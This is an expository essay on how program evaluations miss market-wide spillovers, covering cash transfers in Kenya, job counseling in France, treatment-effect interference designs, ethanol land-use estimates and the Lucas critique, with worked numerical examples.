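About a year and a half after the transfers began, both recipients and households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they would have without the program. The non-recipients' incomes had risen, mostly because they earned more in wages. They had not run down their savings or borrowed more, and recipients had not given them noticeable amounts of money.

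The money had reached them through local businesses. A recipient who buys a chair pays a carpenter, who then has more to spend at the mill. Egger and colleagues estimate that recipients spent about 76 cents of each dollar on things produced locally. If everyone who earns that money spends the same share locally, the next round adds 58 cents, the one after that adds 44 cents, and all the rounds together total about $3.20. Using surveys of households and firms, the researchers estimate that local output actually rose by about $2.50 per dollar given, a ratio economists call a *multiplier*.

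Comparing villages with and without transfers would have hidden much of this. Firms in the two kinds of village had similar revenue, and the small difference could have been due to chance. Yet revenue had risen by an estimated 65% in villages that received transfers and 48% in those that didn't. The average household lived within two kilometers of seven other villages, and people shopped across village boundaries. Gains in the comparison group made the Kenyan program look less effective than it was, whereas the French program had looked more effective than it was because its comparison group was made worse off.

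The new spending barely raised prices, so people could buy more goods with the extra money. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when transfers were at their peak. Egger and colleagues offer a speculative explanation, which is that local businesses had time to spare. The typical shop or workshop had one person working in it, and the average business outside farming saw 1.9 customers an hour. A mill owner who spends much of the day waiting for customers can grind more maize without charging more.

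Other places had less room to expand. Egger and colleagues cite research on an aid program in the Philippines in which protein-rich foods rose 5 to 7% in price. In Mexico, researchers found that cash transfers raised prices noticeably only in remote villages, where outside traders are less able to bring in extra goods.

The Kenyan money also came from donors outside the area. Heckman and colleagues' tuition subsidy had to be funded by taxes within the same economy, which left people with less money. If Kenya's government had taxed the same villages to fund the transfers, taxpayers would have spent less and the multiplier would probably have been smaller.

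The multiplier is less certain than the effect on spending, because the researchers surveyed few households in the months right after the payments, when people probably spent the most. They had announced in advance that they would estimate a multiplier, but hadn't fully specified how. One of them, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chairs its board. The lotteries make it hard for a researcher's hopes to affect the basic comparisons, but estimating a multiplier also involves choices that the lotteries don't determine.

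Spillovers were a still larger part of the benefit in a study of public employment in India. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) examines a reform that improved India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme, which offers paid work to rural households. The authorities introduced the reform in randomly chosen sub-districts first. The reform raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14% and reduced poverty by 26%. But 86% of the extra income came from outside the scheme, mainly because private employers hired more people and paid them more.

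Each of the 157 sub-districts in the study had about 60,000 people, according to an earlier summary, so a whole local labor market could respond. The government did not spend more on the scheme. A smaller trial that randomly picked individual workers and compared their pay with that of other workers would have missed most of the gain, because a private employer who has to raise wages will usually raise them for both groups.

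Wages rose because laborers who could count on public work could turn down poorly paid private jobs. Private employment also rose, which is harder to explain because employers usually hire fewer people when labor costs more. Employers may have been holding wages down to a level at which many people preferred not to work for them, or better-paid workers may have spent more locally. The 2017 version of Muralidharan and colleagues' paper lends some support to the second explanation, since the number of businesses outside farming grew despite the higher wages. Existing employers presumably bore part of the cost, so the benefit to poor households is not the same as the benefit to everyone.

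*Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium* (Franklin, Imbert and colleagues, 2021) studies a public works program that Ethiopia introduced in randomly chosen neighborhoods of Addis Ababa. Participants did less private work, which left employers across the city with fewer people to hire. Because many residents commute, a comparison of neighborhoods would have missed part of the effect on wages. Franklin and colleagues used commuting data and a model to estimate that the complete program raised private wages by 18.6%. The random selection provides good evidence about what happened in the neighborhoods, but the citywide figure also depends on the model.

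### When institutions respond

Prices change because many people make separate decisions, usually without meaning to affect the program, but institutions can respond deliberately. A group that expects to lose from a program can campaign against it, take it to court or demand changes, and may do so before the program affects prices. Acemoglu (2010), in *Theory, General Equilibrium and Political Economy in Development Economics*, warns that predictions from small-scale data can mislead when they leave out either kind of response.

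Political responses are also harder to predict than market responses. An economist who knows how employers react to wages can estimate how 10% more graduates would affect pay. Comparable data rarely exist on whether a union will strike over a particular reform, and the outcome may depend on a single election or court ruling.

Kenya's experience with contract teachers may show how politics can affect a social program. Schools hire extra teachers on short-term contracts, which makes classes smaller and gives the new teachers a strong reason to perform well, because they can lose their jobs. The research network J-PAL describes a trial in 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011 (*The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*). Pupils' test scores improved when a nongovernmental organization ran the program, but not when the government ran it.

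Prices probably don't explain the difference, since both versions ran in the same country at the same time. *Scaling Up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues) attributes it partly to the government's limited ability to carry out the program and partly to political forces that the program's expansion set off.

Only the political part is an adaptive response. A ministry that pays its new teachers late is delivering a weaker program, whatever anyone else does. Permanent teachers who organize against short-term contracts because a national program threatens their jobs are responding to the program, and they would have had much less reason to fight a small pilot. The difference in test scores combines the effects of both causes, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. The distinction matters to a government that wants to try again, because better management could get teachers paid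 on time but might do nothing to win over their colleagues.

### What decides the size and direction

The French and Kenyan programs had opposite spillovers largely because different things were scarce. In France, counseling gave job seekers a better chance at the existing vacancies without adding many more. Shops in rural Kenya needed customers, and the transfers supplied them. Helping people compete for something scarce mainly changes who gets it, but a program that provides more of it can also help people who never took part.

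A tuition subsidy makes college cheaper, but each additional graduate slightly lowers the pay that attracts students, because that pay depends on graduates being scarce. Employers benefit from the fall in graduates' pay, as do workers without degrees whose wages rise. A government that wanted to reduce inequality might welcome it. Whether a wider response counts as harm depends on whose outcomes the evaluator includes.

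French job seekers who were not offered the program were hurt most in occupations where they competed mainly with other graduates. Their estimated loss in fixed-term jobs there was about three times as large as in the whole sample. In occupations with many less-educated applicants, just as many people may have been displaced, but from a larger group. Crépon and colleagues had no data on job seekers outside the program's target group, so their count of lost jobs may be too low.

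Competition among employers also affects whether a public works program that raises wages reduces private hiring. It will tend to do so where many employers already bid for the same workers, but may not where a few employers dominate.

Foresight mostly affects when people adjust to a change in prices. Those who see it coming adjust before it arrives, while others adjust only after making costly choices. Adjusting late is worse for the students in Heckman and colleagues' model, but it looks better in an early evaluation. Organized groups can also act on what they foresee, and unlike individual students, they can stop the program altogether. They are most likely to try when the losses fall heavily on a few people who already meet and bargain together, as teachers do, while the gains are spread thinly among many.

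### Are most programs too small to matter?

Defenders of ordinary trials can reply that most programs never become large enough to change prices. One more person going to college does not change market wages. Heckman and colleagues' results support this. For someone undecided about college, a degree raises earnings after ten years of work by about 30%, whether or not wages can adjust in the model. A training course for 200 people in a city of several million is also too small to affect wages, so evaluating it with a complete model of the city's economy would be a waste of effort.

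The reply is right about such programs, but a program can be large even if it pays each person little. In Heckman and colleagues' simulations, the fixed-wage estimate of additional students is about eleven times too high for both the $500 subsidy and the $5,000 subsidy. The smaller subsidy moves wages less, but it would also attract fewer students even at fixed wages, so the estimate is off by the same proportion. The error is this large because both subsidies cover the whole country. If a single small town offered its residents $5,000, and its graduates looked for work nationwide, the fixed-wage estimate would be about right.

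A program can be small relative to the national economy and still have large effects on a local market. The Kenyan transfers amounted to less than 0.1% of the country's output, but their wider effects were large because people in the area bought most things from one another. An evaluator therefore has to compare the program's size with that of the market in which participants buy, sell or look for work, which may be a few villages or one occupation in one city.

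People also tend to use small trials to argue for large programs, but the gain one person would get alone may be a poor guide to what people would get if everyone took part. In Heckman and colleagues' model, people who stopped at high school would have earned about 31% more with a college education if wages had stayed the same. If everyone had gone to college, the same people would have earned about 70% less than they actually did, because the economy would have had far more graduates than it could use well. The 70% figure is not a reliable estimate, since no country has ever sent everyone to college and the simulation goes far beyond the data. Even so, adding up the individual gains would have predicted a rise in these people's earnings, while the model predicts a fall.

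Evaluators can look for these effects before a program expands if they leave some entire markets untreated. Crépon and colleagues had 47 areas in which nobody received an offer. Without those areas, the researchers would have seen the 2.5-point advantage but could hardly have detected the losses that contributed to it, because they had too little data to show that the harm increased with the share of people who got help.

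## Measuring direct effects and responses separately

Suppose 100 people are looking for an apartment in a town with 50 vacancies, and a researcher gives half of them an AI assistant that applies within minutes of a new listing. Of the 50 people with the assistant, 35 (70%) find a home. Of the 50 without it, 15 (30%) do. The total would still be 50 if everybody had the assistant or if nobody did. The *full-rollout effect*, the average difference in outcomes between everyone having a system and no one having it, is therefore zero, even though the trial seems to show that the assistant raises a person's chance of finding a home by 40 percentage points.

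Although the lottery was fair, people with the assistant took apartments that the comparison group would otherwise have gotten, just as job counseling in France kept some untreated job seekers from getting a stable job. Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. A larger trial would give the same answer. Interference also limits what the treated group's results can show. *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* points out that the effect on treated people is only part of what would happen to them if everyone in the market were treated.

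Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014) explain in *Causal Diagrams for Interference* that interference can work in several ways, each with different conditions for measuring it. A farmer who attends a talk on crop insurance may tell her neighbors what she learned, so her treatment affects them directly. A flu vaccine prevents contagion by keeping the vaccinated person from falling ill and infecting others. A program that assigns children to classrooms changes whom each child learns with.

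Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, unless there is interference, meaning that one person's treatment affects another's outcome. A person's outcome can then depend on exactly who else got the treatment, and a group of 30 people has over a billion possible combinations of treated and untreated members. Researchers therefore have to choose which averages to report.

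### Effects on oneself and on others

Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, use two averages that a single trial can estimate. The *average direct effect* is what a person's treatment does to that person's own outcome while everyone else's treatment stays the same. The *average indirect effect* is what one person's treatment does to everyone else's outcomes, added together. If *n* is the number of people and *W*ᵢ is 1 when person *i* has the treatment and 0 when she doesn't, then

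ADE = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *E*[*Y*ᵢ(*W*ᵢ = 1) − *Y*ᵢ(*W*ᵢ = 0)]

AIE = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *E*[*Y*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ = 1) − *Y*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ = 0)]

Here *E* averages over the ways the lottery could have treated the other people. The full-rollout effect compares two situations that the trial never produced:

FRE = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*Y*ᵢ(everyone treated) − *Y*ᵢ(no one treated)]

In the apartment trial, giving one more person an assistant raises that person's chance of getting an apartment by about 40 percentage points. The number of apartments hasn't changed, so the other 99 people lose about 40 points between them, or 0.4 each. The average direct effect is +40 points and the average indirect effect is −40, so they cancel.

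These averages separate effects by who feels them, not by whether they come from the system itself or from people adapting to it. If a nurse stops checking because she has a triage tool, her extra errors count toward the average direct effect of giving it to her. The apartment hunter's loss to a faster applicant counts toward the indirect effect, even though nobody's habits have changed.

Hu and colleagues prove that the two averages add up to the effect of a small expansion if an independent random draw decides each person's treatment. Raising one person's chance of treatment by one percentage point changes the total of everyone's outcomes, on average, by one hundredth of the combined effect that treating her has on her and everyone else. Summing these changes over all *n* people and dividing by *n* gives one hundredth of ADE + AIE, so ADE + AIE is the rate at which the average outcome changes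 as the treated share grows.

For a full rollout, that rate is only a first-order approximation, because it can change as the rollout proceeds. Hu and colleagues give an example formula with a kind of herd immunity. If the outcome is the chance of staying healthy, the formula gives 0% when nobody is vaccinated and 100% when everybody is. At 30% coverage, vaccinating one more person in every hundred raises the average chance by about 1.4 percentage points, 1.2 of which come from the protection of others. At 50% coverage, the gain is only about 0.9 points. Extending the rate at 30% to the whole population would give a rise of more than 140 points, which is impossible. To predict outcomes at 50% coverage from data at 30%, researchers need a model of how the infection spreads.

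### How prices pass an effect on

In many markets, people affect one another mainly through prices. Munro, Kuang and Wager (2024) show in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* that the indirect effect in such markets depends on three measurable quantities. They start from *excess demand*, the amount people want to buy at a given price minus the amount they want to sell. The market clears at the price where average excess demand is zero.

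Take a village where a share π of families receives a cash grant and everyone buys eggs at price *p*. Let *z*₁ and *z*₀ be average excess demand for eggs among families with and without the grant. The price has to satisfy

π*z*₁(*p*) + (1 − π)*z*₀(*p*) = 0

Now the share of families with the grant rises by a small amount Δπ. At the old price, excess demand would rise by (*z*₁ − *z*₀)Δπ, so the price has to move until excess demand is zero again. If average excess demand changes by *s*<sub>z</sub> for each unit the price rises (a negative number), then

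(*z*₁ − *z*₀)Δπ + *s*<sub>z</sub>Δ*p* = 0, so Δ*p* = −(*z*₁ − *z*₀)Δπ / *s*<sub>z</sub>

Let *y*₁ and *y*₀ be the average health of children in families with and without the grant, and *s*<sub>y</sub> the change in average health for each unit the price rises. Average health changes because more families have the grant, and because every family faces the new price:

Δ*y* = (*y*₁ − *y*₀)Δπ + *s*<sub>y</sub>Δ*p*

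Substituting for Δ*p* and dividing by Δπ gives the two effects:

ADE = *y*₁ − *y*₀

AIE = −*s*<sub>y</sub>(*z*₁ − *z*₀) / *s*<sub>z</sub>

Suppose the grant raises a child's health score by 0.30 at a fixed egg price and makes a family want 2 more eggs a week. Each one-peso price increase cuts average excess demand by 4 eggs, because families buy 3 fewer and farmers offer 1 more, and it lowers the average health score by 0.20. The indirect effect is 0.20 × 2 / (−4), or −0.10. If another 10% of families get the grant, demand at the old price exceeds supply by 0.2 eggs per family, and the price rises by 0.05 pesos. The extra grants raise the average health score by 0.03, and the higher price lowers it by 0.01.

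Munro and colleagues fitted a similar model to data from remote villages in the Philippines. A government cash program there had raised egg prices, and children in families that didn't qualify had become less healthy. In simulated trials, the direct effect on children's height for their age was about +0.32 standard deviations and the indirect effect about −0.13. A trial within a single village would therefore overstate the total benefit by about 70%. The researchers chose the model's ten parameters to match ten facts about the villages, so the match is not evidence that the model is right.

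In an ordinary trial in such a market, families with and without the grant pay the same price for eggs, so the difference between the two groups is a good estimate of the direct effect if the market is large. But the trial can't measure the indirect effect, because it doesn't show how anyone behaves at a different price.

For markets that allocate places by a central rule, such as school admissions, *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (Arkhangelsky and Rutgers, 2025) further divides the indirect effect into two parts. The competition effect comes from people facing different competitors even if the market operates as before, and the market conduct effect comes from any change in how the market operates.

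### Designs that reveal the responses

The simplest solution is to treat different shares of people in separate markets, as the French job-counseling trial did. This design needs many markets that hardly trade with one another, unlike the neighboring villages in Kenya. A company that sells one product nationwide may have only one market.

It also misses any response that reaches all the markets at once. If a trial leads the national government to change the law, the new law applies in both treated and untreated areas, so its effect cancels out of the comparison. Researchers also have nothing to compare with a single strike or court ruling that affects everyone.

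For a single large market, Munro and colleagues propose adding small random price changes to the trial. Suppose an egg in the earlier example costs 8 pesos. The researchers charge half the families 0.1 pesos more and half 0.1 less, and vary what farmers receive in the same way. The changes average out, so the market price hardly moves. At the higher price, average excess demand is 0.8 eggs lower and the average health score is 0.04 points lower, so eliminating one egg of excess demand through a higher price lowers the health score by 0.05 points. The grant adds 2 eggs of demand per family, so its indirect effect is −0.10, as before.

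Munro and colleagues suggest changing prices by about 1 to 2%. Smaller changes give noisier estimates, while larger ones disturb the market and annoy participants. Online marketplaces can make these changes fairly easily, since some already hand out random discounts and bonuses. But the method requires that people affect each other only through prices that the researchers can observe, and that no buyer or seller is big enough to move the price alone. It can't show what people would do at prices far from today's, so it doesn't give the effect of a full rollout unless responses stay proportional to the price change.

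A short trial also misses slow responses. A family that pays 0.1 pesos more for a month may buy fewer eggs, but it won't build a henhouse, and no new farm will open because of a temporary bonus. If the price rose permanently, both might happen, and supply would then respond more than it did in the trial.

Online marketplaces can also randomize buyers and sellers together. Bajari, Burdick and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple Randomization Designs*, most of whom worked at Amazon, use the example of a website that tests more detailed listings. With five buyers and eight sellers, the website could assign them like this:

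| | Sellers 1–4 | Sellers 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers 1–2 | Old listing | Old listing |
| Buyers 3–5 | Old listing | Detailed listing |

Three of the four groups see the old listing, but under different conditions. Buyers 3–5 see old listings from sellers 1–4 and detailed listings from sellers 5–8. If they buy less from sellers 1–4 than buyers 1–2 do, the detailed listings have probably drawn sales away. Sellers 5–8 show old listings to buyers 1–2 and detailed listings to buyers 3–5. If those sellers run out of stock, buyers 1–2 will buy less from them than from sellers 1–4.

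The design works only if researchers can decide the treatment for each pair. A website can show a listing differently to each buyer, but a hospital can't retrain a nurse for only some of her patients. Researchers also have to make assumptions about how spillovers spread. Buyers 1–2 and sellers 1–4 never use the detailed listings with anyone, but if the whole site becomes more popular or more expensive, their trade changes too.

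Another option is to switch the whole market back and forth between treatment and no treatment. Bajari and colleagues warn that the results may be biased if people take longer to adjust than each period lasts. If a website changes its listings every day but sellers revise their prices once a month, the test will mostly measure buyers' reactions at the old prices.

### A simulated market with known effects

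Researchers can't check these methods against the true effects in a real market because they never observe the counterfactual. Demiroglu (2026), in *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover*, built a simulated market where the counterfactuals can be observed. A few firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their combined output rises. Each firm learns by trial and error how much to produce. After 2,500 rounds, some firms start receiving a subsidy of 5 per unit, and Demiroglu measures average profits over the last 500 of 20,000 rounds. Demiroglu then reruns the simulation with the same random events but with no subsidies, with subsidies for all firms, or with one firm's subsidy switched on or off.

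With four firms per market, the effects on profit were as follows.

| Comparison | Change in profit |
|---|---|
| One firm gets the subsidy, other firms' subsidies unchanged | +124.6 |
| Subsidized firms when half get it, compared with no policy | +101.5 |
| Unsubsidized firms when half get it, compared with no policy | −50.0 |
| All firms get it, compared with no policy | +45.6 |

Giving one firm the subsidy raises its profit by about 125, while giving it to all four firms raises each one's profit by only about 46. A subsidized firm produces more, which lowers the price for everyone. When all four are subsidized, much of the subsidy goes to their customers through lower prices.

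Demiroglu then gave standard statistical methods only the data a real researcher would have. When a random half of the firms got the subsidy, every method, from a simple comparison of averages to two forms of machine learning, estimated an effect within 1% of 151.5. That is the gap between subsidized firms, which gained 101.5, and unsubsidized firms, which lost 50. It is 22% above the direct effect and more than three times the full-rollout effect. The overestimate of the direct effect shrank to 16.5% with six firms and 12.7% with eight.

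Demiroglu suggests, but does not test, that the gap exceeds the direct effect because the two groups face different competition. When two of four firms have the subsidy, each subsidized firm has one subsidized rival, while each unsubsidized firm has two. The textbook model of this market supports that explanation. In it, four otherwise identical firms each produce whatever is most profitable given the others' output. When two are subsidized, they earn 361 each and the others earn 196 each, a gap of 165. If one of the unsubsidized firms also gets the subsidy, its profit rises by 128. If one of the two subsidized firms loses it instead, its profit falls by 136.

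The textbook version also shows how much of a "direct" effect can come from other firms' responses. When no firm is subsidized, giving one firm a subsidy raises its profit by 86 if the other three keep their output the same. But its extra output lowers the price, so its rivals cut back, and its gain grows to 144. Demiroglu's direct effect holds the rivals' subsidies fixed but lets their output adjust, so it includes their reaction. In a market with thousands of sellers, one firm's subsidy would hardly affect the others, so the distinction would matter much less.

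No method could estimate the full-rollout effect when every market had the same share of subsidized firms. Demiroglu therefore set the share at 25, 50 or 75% in different markets and had the machine-learning methods account for how many of a firm's rivals had the subsidy. When the subsidy was assigned randomly, the methods' estimates of the full-rollout effect were off by 9% or less. When firms' costs and past profits influenced who got it, the estimates were 3 to 4% too low with four firms and about 25% too low with eight. Varying the share mattered much more than the choice of machine-learning method, which made almost no difference.

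The simulated firms don't plan ahead, and they earned 1.2 to 1.8 times the profit that standard competition theory predicts. The estimates for full rollout extrapolate from shares of at most 75%. They were much worse in markets of 12 or 16 firms, but that comparison isn't a fair test because many of those firms hadn't settled on a stable output. Despite these limits, the main result doesn't seem to depend on how the simulated firms learn, because the simple textbook market gives the same ordering of effects.

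### When nobody can run an experiment

Some responses spread through markets worldwide, leaving no unaffected market for comparison. When American refineries turn corn into ethanol, less corn is left for food and animal feed. Its price rises, and farmers elsewhere may clear forest or grassland to grow more. The clearing releases carbon that no measurement at a refinery or exhaust pipe would detect.

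In 2008, Timothy Searchinger and colleagues used a model of world agriculture to estimate the emissions from land cleared as a result of corn ethanol production, and published the results in *Science*. Ethanol appeared to produce about 20% less greenhouse gas than gasoline before these emissions were counted, but including them raised its total over 30 years to nearly twice that of gasoline.

California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, which regulates the carbon intensity of the state's transport fuels, treats the two kinds of emissions separately. The California Air Resources Board uses one model for the emissions from making and using a fuel, and where land-use emissions apply, it adds a figure for them from economic models. For soybean diesel, for example, the board relied in 2009 on a version of GTAP, a model of world trade, customized for soybeans.

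The land-use figure for corn ethanol has been in dispute ever since. According to *Biofuels LUC Forum Comments* (2025), by the ethanol trade group Growth Energy, the state started at 30 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel and lowered this to 19.8 in 2016. Growth Energy prefers the figure of 3.9 from a 2021 literature review. The Renewable Fuels Association, another ethanol trade group, had earlier pointed to an estimate of 13.9 by economists at Purdue University. Advanced BioFuels USA's *Scientists Urge CARB to Revisit LCFS Land Use Change Penalties* reports that a group of scientists who wrote to the board put the likely range at 6 to 15.

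| Source of the estimate | Grams per megajoule |
|---|---|
| California, 2009 | 30 |
| Purdue economists | 13.9 |
| Scientists' letter to California | 6–15 |
| California, since 2016 | 19.8 |
| Literature review, 2021 | 3.9 |

The highest of these figures is almost eight times the lowest. Ethanol producers gain from a low figure, and their trade groups can choose which studies to quote, so the table probably leans toward low estimates. But the state also cut its own figure by a third. *Review of modifications to indirect land use change modeling* (Leland, Hoekman and Liu, 2018) describes many changes to the state's approach when it re-adopted the rules in 2015.

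Ethanol's emissions from land clearing can depend heavily on how farmers respond to higher prices. Suppose ethanol takes 100 tons of corn away from other uses. If people and livestock consume 20 tons less and better yields on existing fields supply 40, farmers need new land for the other 40. If better yields supply 60 tons, they need new land for only 20, which halves the emissions from clearing. But yields rise for many reasons, and nobody can observe how much they would have risen without ethanol. The Purdue estimate, for instance, allowed for future growth in yields and population, and used more recent data on the world economy.

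Keeping the land-use figure separate lets the state revise it without recalculating the emissions from making and burning the fuel. It also lets a reader who distrusts the economic model use a different figure. But a single figure of 19.8 doesn't show how widely the estimates vary. Leaving land use out would still amount to an estimate of zero, which is lower than any in the table.

The board held a public forum on the subject on November 6, 2025. The Renewable Fuels Association's *Comments on Biofuels and Land Use Change Public Forum* (2025) called the event unbalanced and objected that several speakers were longtime critics. The figure of 19.8 was still in force that December.

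## The Lucas critique and rules of behavior that change

California's land-use estimates depend on how farmers respond to higher prices, and the obvious way to predict that is from how they responded in the past. Most predictions about how people will react to something new also rely on past behavior. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such predictions can fail even when the data are accurate and plentiful, because a new policy can change the behavior that the data describe.

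The economist Tim Harford uses Fort Knox, the heavily guarded vault where the US government stores gold, to illustrate the problem. Nobody has ever robbed it, so its records show no connection between the number of guards and the number of robberies. A statistician relying only on those records could recommend dismissing the guards to save money. But robbers have stayed away because of the guards, and would reconsider if the guards left. The records can't be used to predict how robbers would then behave, because they cover only the period when the vault was guarded.

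### The argument step by step

Lucas was writing about the large economic models that governments used to compare policies, which were sets of equations fitted to past data on spending, investment, wages and prices. The equations summarize people's decisions, such as how many machines firms buy, and Lucas pointed out that these decisions depend on what people expect. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine, for example, considers next year's taxes as well as this year's. Expectations depend in turn on how the government behaves, so when the government adopts a new policy, people who understand it will decide differently. Equations fitted under the old policy then no longer describe people's decisions.

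In his notation, the standard model was

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* contains outside influences such as tax rates, and ε is random disturbance. The numbers in θ describe behavior, for example the share of extra income that households spend. To compare policies, economists estimated θ from past data, put different tax rates into *x*, and left θ alone. Lucas instead described a policy as a rule with its own settings, λ, and let behavior depend on them:

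*x*ₜ = *G*(*y*ₜ, λ, ηₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

where η is another random disturbance. A change in λ now affects the economy twice, once through the taxes people pay and once through θ. The standard method leaves out the second effect. It is safe only if θ is *policy-invariant*, meaning that it stays the same when the policy changes.

### A tax credit that comes and goes

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10%, which are invented figures. Lucas assumes that firms pay 14% a year for their capital and that machines lose 15% of their value each year. Without a credit, using the machine for a year costs $29, of which $14 is interest and $15 is lost value.

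If firms believe the credit is permanent, they expect a new machine to cost $90 this year and every year after, so the yearly cost falls by a tenth, to $26.10.

Now suppose the credit never lasts more than a year, and after any year without it there is a one-in-five chance that it returns. A firm that buys while the credit is available pays $90 plus $12.60 in interest. At the end of the year it owns a used machine worth $85, because new ones cost $100 again, so the year costs it $17.60. A firm that buys without the credit pays $100 plus $14 in interest. Its used machine will be worth $83.30 on average, because the credit may return and make new machines cheaper, so the year costs it $30.70.

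| Situation | Cost of using the machine for a year |
|---|---|
| No credit, and none expected | $29.00 |
| Permanent credit | $26.10 |
| Occasional credit, in a year when it is available | $17.60 |
| Occasional credit, in a year when it isn't | $30.70 |

In Lucas's model, the number of machines firms want rises in proportion to the fall in this cost. The permanent credit lowers it by $2.90, while the return of the occasional credit lowers it by $13.10, about 4.5 times as much. If the credit came and went in alternate years, the ratio would be about 7. Economists at the time estimated the effect of such credits as if firms always expected them to last. Their equations could fit past data well and still give estimates several times too low for a temporary credit. Lucas admitted that his ratio assumes firms adjust fully within a year and would probably be somewhat smaller if they took longer.

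In the last row of the table, firms buy less in years without the credit than they would if there were never a credit, because they would rather wait for it to return. An evaluator who used those years as the counterfactual would overstate how much investment the credit creates.

### Inflation and the baker

The most famous case is the *Phillips curve*, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas built a model in which the tendency is real but the government can't use it to keep unemployment down.

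A baker sees the price of bread rise by more than she expected. She should bake more if customers want more bread, but not if all prices are rising. She can't tell which it is, so she goes by experience. If inflation has caused half of the variation in her price, she treats half of any surprise as extra demand and bakes accordingly. Surprise inflation therefore raises output. But if inflation runs at 4% every year, she comes to expect it and bakes no more than before. If the variance of inflation instead triples, only a quarter of the variation in her price comes from demand, and she responds half as strongly to every surprise.

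In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together in the United States. This did much to persuade economists of Lucas's model, although the decade wasn't a clean test of it because oil prices had also jumped.

Lucas wrote that almost everything in his essay was already implicit in work by Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight, and that Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen had anticipated most of his criticisms. The Norwegian economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had also discussed the same problem, Frisch in 1938 and Haavelmo in 1944. Lucas used the idea to criticize models that governments were using at the time.

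Lucas also granted that those models forecast the next few quarters well. Forecasters kept them accurate by adjusting the equations whenever recent predictions had missed. But he argued that this success is no evidence that a model can compare policies. A model can track an economy closely while people's rules of behavior stay the same or change slowly, and then fail when a new policy changes those rules.

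### New conditions or a new rule

Many responses to a policy don't cause this problem. Suppose a nurse double-checks a triage tool's recommendation whenever the tool reports less than 80% confidence. During a flu outbreak, more patients have confusing symptoms, so the tool reports low confidence more often and she checks more. She still follows the same rule, so a hospital that knew her threshold could have predicted the extra checks. If she later comes to trust the tool more and checks only when it reports less than 60%, predictions based on the old records will overstate how often she checks. In Lucas's notation, the outbreak changes *x* and her growing trust changes θ.

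People can adapt by applying the same rule of behavior to new conditions or by changing the rule. In the tuition simulations, students' rule for deciding whether to enroll stayed the same, so Heckman and colleagues could calculate how students would respond to new tuition and wages.

A model may also fail under an unchanged rule if conditions go far beyond those in the data. For example, nobody knows what the nurse would do if the tool were unsure about every patient. More records from busy days would help with that, but nobody could learn her new threshold from records made before the change, however many there were.

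Her threshold may follow from a more basic rule of checking whenever the errors she expects to catch are worth the time. A hospital that knew this rule, and knew how accurate she believed the tool to be, could have predicted the drop from 80% to 60%. Lucas similarly proposed that economists look for the more basic quantities, such as preferences and technology, that stay the same while thresholds change. He added that people's responses become predictable only when they and the forecaster share a view of what the policy is, so a government that wants to forecast its citizens' reactions should tell them its rule and keep to it.

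### How Goodhart's law differs

People often confuse the critique with Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart put forward in 1975 and which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Suppose a hospital pays a bonus when patients wait less than ten minutes between registration and triage. Staff can earn it by registering patients later. Recorded waits then get shorter even though patients wait as long as before, so the record is no longer a good measure of actual waits.

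Goodhart's law is about measures and targets, but the Lucas critique applies without either. Firms that delay buying machines until a tax credit returns aren't manipulating a statistic, and nobody has set them a target. A target can also mislead when nobody adapts. If a hospital promotes the five nurses who made the fewest errors last month, some of them were just lucky and will make more errors next month.

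The Phillips curve is an example of both, since governments tried to use a regularity for control and people's expectations changed as a result. But the remedies differ. The hospital can choose a measure that is harder to manipulate, such as the time from a patient's arrival at the door, but better measurement of past investment would not have helped anyone predict the effect of the first temporary tax credit.

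### Does it matter in practice?

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) argued in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* that researchers can test whether the critique holds for any particular model. They compared two kinds of small model of the US economy from 1966 to 1997. "Backward-looking" models, the kind Lucas criticized, predict inflation and output from their own past values. "Forward-looking" models include people's expectations and are meant to keep working when policy changes. The backward-looking model stayed accurate after the US central bank changed how it set interest rates in 1979, although the critique implies that it should have broken down. When fitted to data up to 1979, it produced predictions for the next 18 years that had a correlation of over 0.9 with actual inflation and output. Formal tests found no significant break in it at the known dates of policy changes, while the forward-looking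 models clearly failed.

The result is weaker than it looks. The predictions reached only one quarter ahead and used the latest data each time, and Lucas had said these models do that kind of forecasting well. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, the backward-looking model also failed, with a break in 1983, though far less badly than its rivals.

Other economists replied that the usual tests are too weak to find the effect. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique matters by design and found that a standard test could not detect it in small samples. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identified one cause. Common tests assume that random errors are equally large before and after a policy change, but a new policy can also change their size. When they allowed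 for this, they found that the critique did matter for the US policy change of the early 1980s.

The simulations show only that tests can miss the effect, so the result from actual US data matters more. That result is also a partial answer to *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), which reviewed earlier tests and concluded that support for the critique disappears once doubtful models are discounted. Most of those tests were done before anyone had shown how little they could detect.

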